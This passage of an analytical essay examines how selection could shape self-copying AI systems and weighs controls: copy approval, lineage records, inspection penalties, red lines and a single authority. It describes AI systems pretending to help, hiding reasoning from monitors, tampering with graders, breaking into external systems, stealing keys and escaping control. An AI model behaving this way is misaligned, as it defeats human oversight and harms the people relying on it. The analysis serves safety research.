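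A capable AI system might itself limit variation. Omohundro and Bostrom expected such systems to protect their present goals, which would mean testing each successor for changed goals before running it. If the tests worked, a line of systems could grow more capable indefinitely without coming to value replication. This would help people only if the original goals were good.

Checking also uses resources that could go to making successors. If careful systems therefore leave 1.9 successors each per round while careless ones leave 2, the careless ones will outnumber them ten to one after 45 rounds from an equal start. Hendrycks fears a more extreme version, which he calls fitness convergence. Among systems that can edit their own values, those that come to value only their own fitness would outcompete those that also value beauty or friendship.

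That outcome requires intense competition, since a system with no serious rivals can run the tests without being outcompeted. It also requires that valuing fitness for its own sake makes a system spread faster. A system with another long-term goal could choose to spread just as fast for now and pursue its goal later. People would then face the same competition for resources, but from systems that had kept their original values.

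### Limits on inheritance

Seed companies already sell plants that don't pass on their traits reliably. A farmer who replants grain from hybrid maize gets an uneven crop and a lower yield, so most farmers who grow it buy new seed each year. Developers could also make AI systems pass on their traits less reliably, by erasing an agent's notes after each task or by training each new model from different starting weights. Using different starting weights would block most of the hidden preferences that models pick up from one another's text. Erasing notes would also make agents less useful, because they would lose what they had learned about the job.

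In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose treating model variants as genetic material. According to The Brighter Side of News, this would mean recording where adapters and merged models came from and reviewing them before use. Rana and Singh would keep the same records for prompts, memories, tools and the models that assign rewards in training. They point to Continual Harness, a recent system in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during a single run. A regulator who examined the agent only before release would miss these changes.

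If an inspector found that an adapter made agents conceal their mistakes, they could use the records to find which other systems had inherited it. Rana and Singh also want each variant to carry a digital signature that its developer can revoke. But revoking a signature stops a variant only on computers that check signatures. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can skip the check, and so can a replicator that installs its own software. The proposal would do more to keep careful developers from accidentally passing on faults than to stop a system that had already escaped.

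### Control over who gets copied

The most direct measure is to require human approval before an AI system can copy itself. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, reports that Müller and his co-authors want centralised control over reproduction that is "absolute and complete".

Approving every copy by hand would be slow. Lo and Zhao mention that OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. At one minute per agent, approving them would take one person 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. People would probably approve a rule instead, such as a maximum number of copies on certain machines until a certain date, and have software enforce it. The limit would hold only if agents couldn't change it or persuade someone to raise it.

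Designers can also build in dependence. In 2015, biologists altered *E. coli* bacteria to need an amino acid that doesn't occur in nature. In tests on about a hundred billion cells, none evolved a way to live without it. An AI counterpart might be a model that runs only on chips that need people to keep supplying a key. Hendrycks considers making AI systems depend on people to spread, but expects that systems would eventually evolve a way around this. The bacteria could escape only through mutation or by picking up genes, whereas an AI agent might work out how to steal the key.

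People who control copying still have to decide what to reward. Besides objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, Harris suggests a ceiling on fitness, which could also weaken the reward for deception. In the earlier example, capable programs had a fitness of 2.0 if honest and 2.5 if deceptive. If fitness were capped at 2.0, neither kind would gain on the other. They started out equally common, so deceptive programs would make up about half of the population instead of nearly all of it. But the ceiling would also remove any reward for improvement beyond it, and companies competing for customers would resist that.

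Objective criteria can still be bad. The simulated market that charged agents for each token applied its rule perfectly, but the agents became careless.

Hendrycks groups his remedies under objectives, internal safety and institutions. Better objectives would reward systems for what people really want, perhaps by simulating a parliament in which different moral views bargain and vote. Internal safety would include tools for inspecting how a model works, and an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks harmful actions. The institutional remedies include regulation like that of aviation, and a coalition of AI systems that would act against any system trying to dominate the rest.

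An artificial conscience is especially vulnerable to selection, because a copy without one has more options and so may leave more descendants unless people find and stop it. The coalition's weakness is that its members might combine against people. Hendrycks accepts that all his remedies have gaps and recommends using several together, so that one may stop what another misses.

### When controls select for evasion

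Boudry and his critics agree that imperfect controls favour the systems best at evading them. Antibiotics show how quickly this can happen. Suppose one bacterium in a population of a million is resistant, and each course of treatment kills 99.9% of the others. After the first course, about 1,000 ordinary bacteria and the resistant one survive. If the survivors multiply a thousandfold, a second course leaves about 1,000 of each kind.

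But an imperfect control can succeed if it acts before a resistant variant appears. The smallpox vaccine didn't protect everyone, yet vaccination had eradicated the disease by 1980. Suppose each copy of a rogue program would make three more, but defenders stop 80% of them, so each leaves 0.6 copies on average. A population of 100 would make about 150 more copies before it died out. If one new copy in 10,000 is a variant that can evade the defenders, the chance that one appears before the population dies out is about 1.5%. If the defenders wait until there are a million copies, they can expect about 150 such variants.

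Using several controls at once helps too. Doctors treat tuberculosis with a combination of drugs because a bacterium that resists one drug will probably die from another. If one in 100 million resists the first drug and one in 100 million resists the second, only one in 10¹⁶ resists both, provided the two kinds of resistance arise independently. Controls on AI would likewise have to fail for different reasons, since three monitors that run on the same model might all miss the same trick.

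Animal bodies contain the most successful controls on replication that we know of. Selection among the cells of a body favours those that divide without restraint, which is how cancer develops. Most cells divide only when they receive signals from others, and many destroy themselves if their DNA is badly damaged. The immune system kills some of the abnormal cells that remain. Elephants have many more cells than people but seem to die of cancer less often. One likely reason is that they have about 20 copies of TP53, a gene that helps stop damaged cells from dividing, while people have one. Cancer still causes about one in six human deaths, though mostly after the age at which people have children.

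Animals' controls on cancer last because selection among animals maintains them. An animal that dies young of cancer leaves fewer offspring, so the genes behind weak controls become rarer. A tumour's ways of evading the controls nearly always die with the animal. A line of AI systems would gain nothing from a control that just reduced its numbers, and an evasion that worked once could spread to other systems as text. People could favour compliance by giving more computing power to systems that accept inspection, but this would work only if those systems did better than ones that merely pretended to accept it.

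Lo and Zhao work out when they would. In their model, a system can ignore people's interests, help people, pretend to help, or escape from human control. If inspectors judge that a system is not helping, they cut its number of copies by a fraction π. With c as the cost of helping and ε as the inspectors' error rate, the numbers of copies that the first two kinds leave, compared with an unpenalised system, are:

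ignoring people: 1 − (1 − ε)π

helping people: (1 − c)(1 − επ)

Pretending and escaping avoid the penalty but have their own disadvantages. The table is based on the assumptions that helping carries a disadvantage of 10%, pretending 15% and escaping 20%, and that inspectors misjudge one system in ten.

| Penalty (π) | Ignores people | Helps | Pretends to help | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
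| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Helping people does best only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. If the penalty is lighter, ignoring people does better. If it is heavier, helpful systems lose so much through inspectors' mistakes that pretending to help does better.

The formulas also suggest that accurate inspection matters more than severe penalties. If inspectors misjudged only one system in 20, helping would remain the best strategy even with a penalty of 100%. No penalty would make helping the best strategy if pretending carried a disadvantage of only 10.5%.

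Lo and Zhao cite evidence that AI systems already respond to imperfect checks in similar ways. When developers strongly penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, the models began to hide it. In a 2026 test at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents directed much of their activity at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face's systems. Neither case involved selection among systems that copied themselves, but both show that current models can produce the variants such selection would favour.

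Controls would also have to last. If people stopped favouring helpful systems, and helping left a system with 5% fewer copies each generation, the ratio of helpful to selfish systems would fall to about 8% of its former value within 50 generations.

### Red lines and thresholds

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and proposed a set of red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This covered exact copies as well as new systems of similar or greater ability. The statement does not bind any company or government, and Palisade's experiments suggest that some open-weight models can already copy themselves under easy conditions.

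Some companies now give replication less weight in their safety frameworks. Anthropic's first framework, in 2023, treated early signs of autonomous replication as a reason for stricter safeguards. A 2024 revision replaced this threshold with a checkpoint that leads to further testing. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists autonomous replication as a subject for research, outside the main categories whose thresholds require safeguards. Both frameworks have thresholds for AI that can speed up AI research.

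The European Union's AI Act lists models that make copies of themselves among the possible risks of powerful general-purpose AI, in one of the recitals, the explanatory passages that precede the rules. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce such risks, but it does not ban replication or set a limit on a model's ability to replicate.

Rana and Singh propose more specific rules, which would bar agents from renting cloud computers or deploying themselves without supervision, and would require developers to show that they could shut an agent down in unfamiliar conditions. An inspector could check compliance with these rules more easily than with a general ban on being able to replicate. The rules would still apply only to developers that a regulator could find.

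### Substrate-needs convergence

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that no control could outlast selection. Their argument, which they call substrate-needs convergence, is about AI that no longer needs people and so has to make and replace its own chips, factories and power stations. Even a single AI system that ran everything would have a huge number of parts that differed in structure and in the code they stored. Parts and code whose effects helped to maintain or multiply them would become more common.

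To correct effects that endangered people, a controller would have to detect them, predict where they would lead and intervene in time. But it could model only a tiny fraction of such a large system's effects on the world, and selection would favour the ones it missed. Many of these would be dangerous, Landry and Ellen argue, because machines need different conditions from people. Making chips involves melting silicon at about 1,400°C, for example, and finished hardware can survive temperatures and pressures that would kill a person. On this view, giving the AI good goals at the start wouldn't help, because selection would eventually undermine whatever kept it to those goals.

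Inheritance is a problem for the argument. A chip that happens to last longer than others has no offspring. A factory makes the next chip from a stored design, which it can check for errors, so the first chip's lucky quirks are not passed on, just as the DNA in the hen's wing is not passed on to her chicks. The AI would probably change its designs to imitate the chips that lasted, which could pass on their quirks, but it could test the new design for harmful effects before using it.

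A controller also doesn't have to predict everything. If a harmful variant increases by 1% a round and inspections remove 2% of its copies, it will dwindle. Landry and Ellen could answer that some harm comes from many parts acting together, with no single variant to remove. But a controller could still measure the result, such as the composition of the air, and shut down factories until it improved. The controller would need enough power over the factories and a continuing reason to use it, and Landry and Ellen's argument gives some grounds to doubt that it would have both.

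Critics also question the speed of the process, since a pressure that would win given unlimited time might have no noticeable effect before the sun dies. Ellen expects human extinction within hundreds of years at most. One of his reasons is that energy use has grown exponentially for about a thousand years, and if this continued, waste heat would make the earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. This is a good reason to think that the growth will stop, but it doesn't show how fast selection would act on an AI's parts, a rate Ellen has not calculated.

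### One authority

If competition makes selection dangerous, one solution is to end it. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom argued that this might take a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. It could be a world government or an AI system stronger than all its rivals together. A singleton could tax systems that copied themselves quickly, support those with traits people valued, and take as long as it needed to test each successor. Landry and Ellen would reply that its parts would keep evolving. Even so, it could be careful without being outcompeted by outside rivals.

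Complete control over copying could do great harm. Small models can run on cheap household devices, so an authority that wanted such control would have to monitor people's homes as well as data centres. If the authority came to serve only its rulers, no rival could replace it. Müller and colleagues hold that when society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. But by that standard, we would also have to plan for the worst that an all-powerful authority could do, such as impose a permanent tyranny.

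A single authority would also repeat any mistake everywhere. In the 1840s, much of Ireland's population depended on one variety of potato, which had almost no resistance to a newly arrived blight, and about a million people died in the famine that followed. If one authority chose every AI system using the same flawed test, all the systems might share a fault that the test missed.

A more limited authority could control only the largest data centres and the most capable models, which are easier to find because they need a lot of hardware and electricity. This would leave people much freer and might keep the strongest systems from copying themselves without permission. Small models could still escape, and people would have to keep searching for the copies.
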